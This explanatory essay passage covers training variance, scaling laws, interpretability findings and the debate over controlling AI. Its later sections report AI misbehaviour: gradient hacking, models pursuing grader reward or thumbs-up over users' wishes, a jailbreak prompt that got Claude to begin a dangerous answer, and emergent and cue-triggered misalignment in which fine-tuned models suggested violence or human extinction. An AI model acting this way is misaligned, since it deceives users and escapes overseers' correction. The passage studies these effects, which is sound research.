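Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much seeds matter in fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. The model's accuracy varied more between three seeds than with any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested, which overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, of 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds for each version, and that confirming one of 3.2 points would take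 about 40. Other behaviour hardly changed between seeds. The model always reasoned in Greek, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports much steadier scores. Three runs of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems, raised its score on one mathematics test from 77.8% to 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Its score on a programming test dropped and recovered in all three runs, falling from 37.5% to about 15.5% after 20 steps and rising to about 48% by the end of training.

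The results are compatible because a 15-point gain is easy to see despite the variation between seeds, while a 3-point effect may not be. Three seeds are also too few to reveal an outcome that happens in one run out of ten.

Pretraining can also go wrong by chance. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models with an ordinary recipe, varying only their starting weights and the order of their data. Five ended with a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Failures like these are less troubling than those of BERT because they are visible in the ordinary score. When training succeeds, the broad internal structure may also be similar across runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found this in small language models trained from four seeds, which fits the universality hypothesis.

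A developer could respond by training many models and keeping the one that does best on the harder test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether seeds that produce high certified robustness on one test set also do so on a second. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that very small changes to an image will not change the model's answer. For handwritten digits, the results on the two sets were closely related, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so choosing the best-scoring seed would have helped much less than its score suggested. Developers cannot afford to train the largest models from scratch dozens of times, so this option is hardly available for them, and evidence about how much those models depend on their seeds is indirect.

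### What a fixed seed settles

The training recipe does not reveal what was learned, even when developers try to avoid this variation by fixing the seed. Training then becomes an ordinary calculation with one result, and the recipe and the seed together determine every weight.

In practice, a fixed seed does not guarantee identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In a standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that do many additions at once do not always do them in the same order.

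In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that slightly changing a single weight near the start of training was enough to lead a network to a different solution. They removed all randomness from training, including randomness from the hardware. They then trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, made a small change to the copy, and trained both identically from there.

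One of their measures of difference was the loss barrier, the highest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

as α goes from 0 to 1. L is the loss, and θ and θ′ are the final weights of the two networks. The formula measures how far the loss rises on the straight line between them. In the network that outputs w1·w2·x, the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of 0. Halfway between them is (0, 0), where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Those two solutions compute the same function, which means that a barrier alone does not prove a difference in behaviour. Kwok and colleagues therefore also reordered the units to find the best match between two networks, and compared their internal values.

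The two networks in each pair reached similar accuracy. This fits Stein and Raidl's view that how well training goes depends more on the distribution of the starting weights than on their exact values, although the exact values can still determine which solution training reaches. The sensitivity faded quickly as training continued, and pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones. But the sensitivity varied a lot between tasks, and for some language models more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. Using wider networks and raising the learning rate more gradually reduced the sensitivity early in training but did not remove it.

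Determinism guarantees that people can reproduce a model by running the training again, but a fixed seed does not help them foresee what the model will do before training it. Weather forecasters can blame a wrong prediction on imperfect measurements of the air, but as Stein and Raidl point out, machine learning researchers have no such excuse, because they have the exact rule, the exact starting point and all the data. Even if they know that a BERT model came from seed 42, they have to train it and test it to find out whether it can handle swapped sentences.

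If a training run is reproducible, an auditor could check that a published model came from the recipe its developer describes, and a programmer can repeat a failed run to find a bug. Reproducibility is less useful for finding out what a particular part of the recipe contributed. Suppose a developer removes one document from the training data, keeps the seed, and gets a model that behaves differently. The document's content may have caused the change. But if the document would have appeared early in training, almost any small disturbance at that point might have led the run to a different solution. The developer would need to repeat the comparison with many seeds to tell the two explanations apart.

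## What can be predicted from training and what inspection adds

The 100 BERT models differed widely on swapped sentences, but their ordinary test scores were almost the same. Some results of training are regular even when the weights are not. Researchers who study training try to find and explain these regularities, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability start from the finished model and try to trace how it computes its outputs.

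### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of training is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. Mechanics describes how forces move objects, and in training the gradient acts like a force that moves the weights. The theory would start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It would not track individual weights, just as the theory of gases does not track individual molecules.

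Simon and colleagues see complexity, rather than opacity, as the main obstacle, partly because nobody has a simple description of natural data. Physicists have often made progress on complex systems by solving simplified cases and looking for laws that hold on average, and Simon and colleagues think the same methods are working in deep learning.

The network from the last section that outputs w1·w2·x is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose its input is 1, its label is s, and both weights start at the same small positive value. Let u be the product w1·w2, which starts at u₀. With a squared loss and very small steps, the solution is

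u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−4st)),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Now suppose a network has two such pairs of weights, one for a strong pattern in the data (s = 4) and one for a weak pattern (s = 1), and both products start at 0.01. At t = 0.5, the network has learned 88% of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one. By t = 1.5, it has learned practically all of the strong pattern and 80% of the weak one.

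Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that networks with many layers but no nonlinear functions learn in this order under certain starting conditions. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and this ordering may be one reason. But a network without nonlinear functions can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no general theory yet covers realistic networks.

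Another simplification is to imagine a network with infinitely many units in each layer. Depending on how the designers scale its output, such a network can be "lazy", meaning its weights barely move while its outputs change, or "rich", meaning its units come to respond to patterns in the data. Finite networks behave similarly. In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 200 units to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The theory can therefore predict something about the inside of a network, but only in broad terms.

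Researchers have also clarified the role of the learning rate η. If the curvature of the loss, meaning the rate at which its slope changes, is constant and greater than 2/η, each step of gradient descent overshoots by more than the last. The one-weight model in the first section had a curvature of 8, so its learning rate had to be below 0.25, which is why 0.05 worked and 0.3 did not. In deep networks, the curvature in the steepest direction usually rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near it. Researchers can largely explain why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

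Some of this work already saves money. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, but it stays almost constant if developers scale the settings in a particular way. They can then tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one.

### A scaling law in numbers

The most useful regularities so far are scaling laws. Within a family of similar models, the test loss falls as a predictable power of the amount of computation, the amount of data or the number of weights. The constants in this example are invented, but the form is typical:

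L(C) = 1.5 + 2C^(−0.1)

C is the amount of computation, measured in multiples of the smallest training run. L is the average loss per word, and e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next word.

| Computation | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 3.09 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 2.76 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 8.2% |
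| 10,000 | 2.30 | 10.1% |

A developer could run the three smallest experiments, fit the curve and predict the losses of the other two before running them. On this curve, halving the part of the loss above 1.5 takes 1,024 times as much computation.

The developer still has to measure the exponent, here −0.1, because nobody can reliably calculate it from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler found from observations long before anyone could explain them.

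An average over all text is also a poor measure of any one skill. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and training raises the model's probability for the correct answer from 14% to 90%. The loss on those words falls from about 2 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.00019, far too little to show in the table. The loss would fall by the same amount whether the model had memorised the sums or learned a procedure that works for new ones. Developers therefore cannot use scaling laws to determine which mechanism a model has learned, or how it will behave on a rare kind of input.

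### Which examples shaped an output

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples made a model give a particular output. The direct test is to remove an example and retrain the model, but this takes too much computation for large models. Barez and colleagues survey methods that need less. One of them, OLMoTrace, searches the training text for passages that match the output word for word. This finds copying but misses examples that influenced the output without sharing its wording.

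Other methods estimate how the weights would have responded if an example had been absent. Take a model that outputs w times its input, and fit it by least squares to three examples, with inputs 1, 1 and 2 and labels 2, 4 and 6. The best weight is 3, so the model predicts 30 for an input of 10. Without the second example, the best weight would be 2.8 and the prediction 28. A standard estimate gets close to this without any retraining:

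change in w ≈ −x(y − wx) / Σx² = −1 × (4 − 3) / 6 ≈ −0.17

The numerator measures how strongly the example pulls on the weight, and the denominator measures how firmly all the data together hold the weight in place. The estimated prediction is 28.3. The formula gives the third example no influence because the model already fits it exactly, and removing it would in fact leave the weight at 3.

For a large network, the denominator becomes a table with a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. The TracIn method avoids the table by adding up, over the training run, how much the steps on one example changed the loss on the output in question.

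These estimates assume that training without the example would have ended near the same solution. That is doubtful for examples seen early in training, when tiny changes can lead to a different solution. A correct list of influential examples may also explain very little. For the student model that preferred owls, those examples would be lists of numbers in which nobody could find any reference to owls.

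### More features than units

A single unit in a trained language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to inspect the model one unit at a time. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many internal values. Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if its strength predicts whether a concept is present and changing it affects the model's behaviour accordingly. Many known features are directions, meaning fixed proportions in which a set of values rises and falls together.

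According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have units. Two units can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can calculate a feature's strength by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and treating a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the result is correct. If A and B are both present, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and the result is half strength for A and B and zero for C. The arrangement works well when few features are present at once. Someone who looked only at the first unit would see it respond to all three features and might conclude that it had no clear meaning.

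Superposition is still unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that units can respond to several concepts even when a network has enough units to give each concept its own.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a long list. It takes a set of internal values h and calculates a strength z for every feature, most of which should be zero. It then uses these strengths to build a reconstruction ĥ of the original values. Training reduces the loss

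‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|.

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises the use of many features. Researchers then collect the texts on which each feature is strongest, give it a label such as "river bank", and check the label by changing the feature's strength in the model.

The loss is lower for shorter descriptions, even if they don't match the parts that the model uses. When A and B are both present in the example above, the autoencoder can reconstruct the values exactly with A and B at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If its list also has room for a feature "A and B together", with the direction (0.5, 0.87), it can reconstruct the same values with a penalty of only λ. It may therefore learn the combination even if the model treats A and B separately. Barez and colleagues describe a similar fault in practice, where a feature for words that start with S may not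 activate on "short" because a separate feature for the word "short" activates instead.

The results also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. When researchers train several autoencoders with different seeds on the same model and data, often fewer than half of the features recur, although common and clear features are more stable than rare ones. The model is identical each time, so the differences come from the autoencoders. Barez and colleagues recommend treating any one list of features as an approximate description and checking important findings with several seeds.

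### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a set of features or parts of a network that work together to produce some behaviour. One well-understood circuit continues repeated sequences, such as predicting that C comes next in the text A B C A B. One part of the attention mechanism, the previous-token head, adds information about the preceding word to each word's internal values, so the values at C contain a trace of B. When the model reaches the second B, another part, the induction head, finds the word with a trace of B, which is C, and copies it as the prediction.

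A diagram of a circuit is only a hypothesis until researchers test it by changing the model. They can switch off the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears, or switch off everything else and see whether it remains. They can also run the model on two different prompts and copy some internal values from one run into the other. If those values represent what the researchers think they do, the output should change in a way they can predict.

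Real circuits seldom pass tests perfectly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. This is partly because models often have several mechanisms for one task. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, with each day's jurors reading notes left by earlier ones. If some jurors stayed at home, others would do the absent jurors' work. Similarly, switching off one mechanism may have little effect because another compensates, even if the model normally relies on the first.

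### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder describes the values at one place in a model, whereas a transcoder imitates what the layers do to those values, so researchers can follow the effect of one feature on later ones. For each prompt, they added a correction for whatever the transcoder missed and drew a diagram of the features that contributed most to the output.

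For the sum 36 + 59, the diagram contained two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer. It included a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path determined the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the correct answer.

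The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in words and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The diagram for the sum had the same input, addition and sum features as before, including the rough estimate, which is not part of the method Claude described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Queloz and Beckmann argue more generally that it is risky to draw the inferences about language models that we usually draw about people, such as that someone who can do a sum and explain the method used that method.

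The same addition features were active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a list of scientific references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the year of publication, which it could find by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active at that point. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is labeled correctly, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8 and the researchers changed the original model, not just the diagram.

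Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them. Barez and colleagues report that, in a related test on a smaller model, a version that ran entirely on transcoder features made the same top prediction as the original for only about half of the prompts.

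### One addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. Because language models represent the months as points on a circle, a natural guess would have been that the model moves six steps around the circle instead, much as the Clock procedure would.

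They showed this by copying internal values between prompts. When they copied the relevant values from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. Across all the month questions, the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never output a month. Two questions with the answer March, but with sums of 3 and 15, gave different numbers. Copying also worked in the other direction. Values from 6 + 8 made the model answer a question about months with "February", and such transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

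The method could also locate a mistake. The model often fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?". In 63% of the tests on questions the model got wrong, the copied values still produced the correct sum (30 in this example). The model had added correctly but made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

Much of the addition takes place in 28 units of the model's 18th layer, about 0.2% of the units of that type in the layer. When Feucht and colleagues set these units to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums dropped from 95% to 24%. When they kept these units and set the others in the layer to zero, it dropped only to 86%. The rest of the model was running normally in both tests, so the 28 units do not carry out the whole addition on their own. The researchers did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

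The units represent a sum by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The circle of 100 could distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, while they are on opposite sides of the circle of 2. When the researchers switched off the two units for the circle of 2, the model gave more probability to the neighbours of the correct answer. The circles also suggest why the copied values sometimes produced 114 instead of 14, since numbers that differ by 100 have the same position on every circle.

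Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months inside the model at the word "August", but not where layer 18 adds the numbers. Anyone who had found the circle without testing its effects would probably have described the wrong mechanism.

### Whether a finding holds in the next model

Claude and Llama both reuse parts of their addition machinery in unexpected settings, and both combine exact information about the last digit with information about size. But two research teams studied the models with different tools, so it is hard to tell how similar the mechanisms are, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that the mechanism they found exists in other models.

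The universality hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. In its weak form, as Barez and colleagues define it, separately trained models learn similar algorithms, although they may encode them differently. In its strong form, their internal representations also converge. They find the weak form better supported, because similar features and circuits, such as induction heads, keep appearing in different models. The strength of this support depends on how broadly one describes an algorithm, as the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza showed.

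The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a version of the strong form. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. To test this, researchers can give captions to a language model and the matching photographs to a vision model. For each item, they list its nearest neighbours in both models and count how many appear on both lists. Simon and colleagues report that better language models are more similar to vision models. They also describe image generators with different architectures that produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

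The strongest objection concerns how similarity between models is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected the scores for chance similarity, which can grow with network size. After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items no longer increased with model size, but measures based on nearest neighbours still showed convergence. The paper proposes a more modest hypothesis, that capable models converge on which things are close neighbours.

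*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measures depend only on which items are related, while the measures of the whole arrangement also depend on numerical distances. Two maps can both place Paris closer to Brussels than to Rome but show different distances. When the researchers compared relations alone, they found convergence across the whole arrangement as well as among neighbours. The more exactly they required distances to match, the weaker the convergence became. So models seem to be more similar in which things they represent as alike than in how far apart they place them.

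Representations that look the same may not be usable in the same way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every model they examined, part of the representation repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They trained three networks with different architectures on the same text, then tested whether a simple classifier could use each network's representation to tell odd numbers from even ones and to find the last digit. A score of 0% means the classifier did no better than guessing, and 100% means it was always right.

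| Source of the representation | Repeating pattern | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM, an older design | Yes | About 0% | About 0% |
| How often each number occurs in the text, with no model | Yes | About 0% | About 0% |

Their proof uses a simple construction to explain how this can happen. Represent each number by a single value:

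e(n) = last digit + B × (number of tens)

If B is 0.001, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 3 have values between 3 and 3.1, so the last digit is easy to read from the value. If B is 1, the last digit still contributes the same repeating pattern, but nobody could recover the digit from the value, because 3, 12, 21 and 30 all have the value 3.

Fu and colleagues also changed the training text to find out where the usable structure comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often each number occurred overall, the repeating pattern survived but the classifier did no better than chance. When they limited each passage to one or two numbers, the classifier did worse on last digits than with the original text. The usable structure therefore depends on which words and other numbers appear near a number in the text, as well as on the architecture and the update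 rule. Under favourable conditions it is robust, and it appears in models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. A researcher who moves to a new model can reasonably expect to find familiar features, but has to test again whether the model uses them in the same way.

### Questions for each kind of research

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model can't inspect it yet, so scaling laws and small experiments are the only guide to how much the loss will fall and which learning rate to use. If the finished model later names the wrong month, neither its loss nor a list of influential documents would show that it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues could find that out only by intervening inside the model.

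Inspection can find a mechanism without explaining why training produced it. To explain that, researchers have to watch training or change it, as Fu and colleagues did. Watching training has shown, for example, that induction heads appear abruptly, at the same time as models become much better at learning from their prompts. Simon and colleagues hope for more exchanges of this kind between learning mechanics, which they compare to physics, and interpretability, which they compare to biology. They don't expect equations alone to explain what a model's features mean.

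For some purposes, observing behaviour is enough. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal values did no better than agents with only transcripts of its behaviour. Barez and colleagues also complain that researchers often present hand-picked successes and seldom compare their methods with simpler ones, which rewards persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

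A partial explanation can also create false confidence. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin a dangerous answer. After one sentence, the model wrote "However" and refused to continue. In their diagram of the model's computation, features for the start of a new sentence promoted the word "However". When they switched these features off and held the attention patterns fixed, as their method assumes, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However". But the model continued the dangerous answer when they let the attention patterns change in response. The features mattered mainly through their effect on attention, which the diagram left out, so a developer who relied on it could have removed these features and made the model less safe.

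## Controlling a model that is only partly understood

A developer can change a model's behaviour without knowing how the model produces it. The perceptron's update rule, for example, corrects a weight after a mistake whether or not anyone knows what that weight does. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue more generally that developers who can read and adjust all of a model's weights can control the model even if they don't understand it. They put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%.

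### Control through the gradient

Without the gradient, a developer would have to change one weight at a time and rerun the model to see how the loss changed. For a model with a billion weights, that would take a billion runs, while calculating the gradient takes about as much computation as a few runs.

Pope and Belrose compare controlling AI with how people influence each other. Parents can set an example, reward and punish, but they can't adjust a child's brain directly, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents ask. Most people still grow up reasonably considerate. Developers have much more precise methods, so Pope and Belrose expect them to do better with AI. Developers also choose a model's training inputs, and can restore an earlier copy to repeat an experiment as often as they like. As models improve, each controllable generation could help control the next.

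Pope and Belrose apply the argument even to hidden plans. If a model were secretly planning to kill someone, they write in a passage Byrnes quotes, gradient descent "will notice this and make it less likely". They reason that the parts of the network that make the plan could be retrained to improve the model's performance instead. Conjecture's *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* supports this with a similar argument about whether a model could protect its goals by interfering with its own training. If a circuit makes the outputs worse, gradient descent adjusts each part of it in proportion to that part's contribution to the loss.

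The argument works only for circuits that affect the loss. Take a model that outputs w·x1 + v·x2, where the correct output is always 3·x1. With a squared loss, the gradients are

2(output − label)·x1 for w, and 2(output − label)·x2 for v.

Suppose x2 is 0 in every training example and v starts at 5. Training moves w to 3 and reduces the loss to 0, but the gradient for v is always 0, so v stays at 5. If x2 is then 1 when a customer uses the model, the output will be wrong by 5. A penalty on large weights would gradually shrink v, so unused parts of a network don't always survive. But it would be much less likely to remove a part that also improves the output on the training data.

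### Objections from Soares, Byrnes and Marks

Nate Soares, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, replied that developers who have the weights are still far from understanding them. He also expected that people would learn from research on the inside of models how to make them more capable before they learned how to make them safe. Pope answered that this missed his point, which was that an optimiser with access to the weights gives better control than one without it, even if the person using it has no idea how the model works.

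Soares also distinguished a model that can work out what people want from one that acts on it. He compared Pope and Belrose to someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce and is pleased with the results. The squirrels' success would be no evidence about whether they would invent birth control, as humans did, if they became clever enough. Pope rejected the comparison because evolution and gradient descent work differently, and any inference from one to the other must account for those differences. He also argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and use in its decisions, so a model would acquire them before it became capable enough to be very dangerous.

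*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* restates Soares's distinction in terms of training. A capable model with almost any goal could score well if it understood that a high score would help it reach that goal. Gradient descent would then make the model better at scoring well, but would not push it toward a different goal.

Byrnes objected that the essay assumes future AI will resemble current language models, whose weights normally stay fixed while people use them. He expects powerful systems to keep learning as people do, so the system in use would differ from the one its developer tested. Belrose answered that developers could include continued learning in their experiments, interrupt a system's reasoning at any time and restore the system to an earlier state. Byrnes thinks Belrose underestimates how much such a system would learn. Like the founder of a new company, it would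 have to master an unpredictable mix of subjects over several years, and no standard set of tests could cover them all.

Byrnes also pointed out that a reliable method of control helps only if people use it. Some developers might skip it to get ahead of competitors or because they didn't believe in the danger, and some might deliberately build a system that nobody controls. This objection applies to the 1% estimate, not to the technical argument. For systems trained much like current language models, Byrnes found many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible, along with many pessimistic ones.

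The researcher Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's reply, agreed that access to the weights is a real advantage but worried that training rewards outputs that look good to human evaluators. If a subtle error makes an answer look better than it is, gradient descent will strengthen the error. A helpful inductive bias won't prevent this, because the misleading answer gets a higher reward.

In another of Marks's examples, users press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with a model's answer. If happy users and button presses always go together in training, the model could learn to pursue either one. Marks thought it was not obvious which it would pursue, since both are simple ideas for a model that knows a lot about the world.

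Some pessimists accept that gradient descent is very powerful but draw the opposite conclusion, because a model that pleases its evaluators even when they are mistaken will get more reward than an honest one. Cold Takes' *appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative ai* argues that anyone who expects a powerful model to behave otherwise must believe that gradient descent consistently fails in a particular way, and should be able to name it.

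So the disagreement is mostly about generalisation. Pope and Belrose's argument depends on the behaviour that developers reward in training carrying over to situations where it is no longer the only way to get a high score. Researchers can test this by training a model in a setting where two goals always coincide, then observing what it does after the goals have been separated.

### A coin at the end of the level

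In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a model to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. The model received a reward for touching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

The researchers then placed the coin elsewhere. The model still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin and went to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

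The researchers specified the reward correctly, giving it only for the coin. But "touch the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the gradient could not favour either goal, and the learning algorithm's inductive bias determined which one the model learned. The ordinary score couldn't reveal the problem, because a model with the wrong goal would score perfectly on any number of new levels with the coin in the usual place.

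When the researchers put the coin in a random position in a small share of the training levels, the model ignored it much less often. This did not require understanding any of the weights, which supports Pope and Belrose. But the researchers had to realise that the coin and the end of the level were separate goals, and such a distinction is much easier to notice in CoinRun than in a conversation with a language model.

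### Helping the user or pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a person, a program or another model grades a language model's work. Users usually want what the grader rewards, so a model that tries to help its users is hard to distinguish from one that tries to get high scores.

Researchers could try to separate what a model's grader wants from what its users want, much as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level. They could teach copies of the model that the grader and users want different things, and then observe whose wishes each copy follows. If copies from later in training followed the grader's more often, that would support Marks's concern about the thumbs-up button and mean that more training does not always bring more control.

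More varied training could make a model more likely to adopt strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward is one of them. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a system's performance in environment i is

s_i + g,

where s_i is a skill that helps only in that environment and g is a strategy that helps in all of them. Everything starts at 0, and training reduces the squared difference between the performance and 1, averaged over k environments. An update in one environment raises s_i and g equally, but updates from every environment raise g. So g grows k times as fast as each s_i, and at the end of training g = k/(k + 1).

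| Training environments | Performance due to the specific skill | Performance due to the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |

In a new environment, the system has no specific skill, so its behaviour depends on g alone. Developers train on varied tasks because the results are excellent if g is a habit of reading instructions carefully. But if g is a habit of working out what the grader rewards, the same variety spreads that habit to tasks for which nobody trained the model.

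This matters most for a base model that other companies reuse. A narrow model that learns to exploit the scoring of one game might do no harm outside it. If large models behave like the simple system above, a model trained on thousands of kinds of task is more likely to learn strategies that work for all of them, and every system built on its weights may inherit those strategies. The calculation leaves out most of what happens in a full-sized training run, and it doesn't imply that the general strategy a model learns will always be to seek reward. If honest work earns as much reward in most environments and is easier to learn, training on varied tasks could favour honest work.

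### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money and said that humanity should be wiped out. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

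The effect appeared in only a minority of answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two kinds of control model that Betley and colleagues also trained. One learned from secure code. The other learned from insecure code that users in the examples requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither showed the same broad misalignment. Since the second control learned to write much the same code as the misaligned models, the code alone can't explain the effect. The assistant's implied intentions in the examples seem to have mattered too.

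Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that the educational version was less safe than it had seemed. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples, it gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled its training data, for example by stating that the task was for educational purposes.

They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy other researchers had proposed. They asked the resulting models the usual eight questions, first alone and then with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

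| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Questions alone | With the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but did so 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. Training models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation had a similar result. These models passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the code.

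These remedies reduced misalignment overall, and most prompts contain no such cues. But the remedies changed behaviour mainly on inputs like those in the remedial training. In the two-weight model above, this would mean correcting w and leaving v unchanged.

Misalignment can spread without any harmful text. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a teacher model, misaligned by training on insecure code, passed its misalignment to a student through lists of numbers, a process called subliminal learning.

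### How much models differ

Emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model and the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models with public weights on 13 datasets that can cause it. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out items from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

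Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. If the rate rises from 60% to 80%, Δ is 0.5, because the model has gone half of the way to the worst possible result. If it rises from 0% to 20%, Δ is 0.2.

Δ averaged 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B across all datasets and behaviours. Larger models were not clearly safer. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The control models hardly changed, so the training answers must have caused most of the effect.

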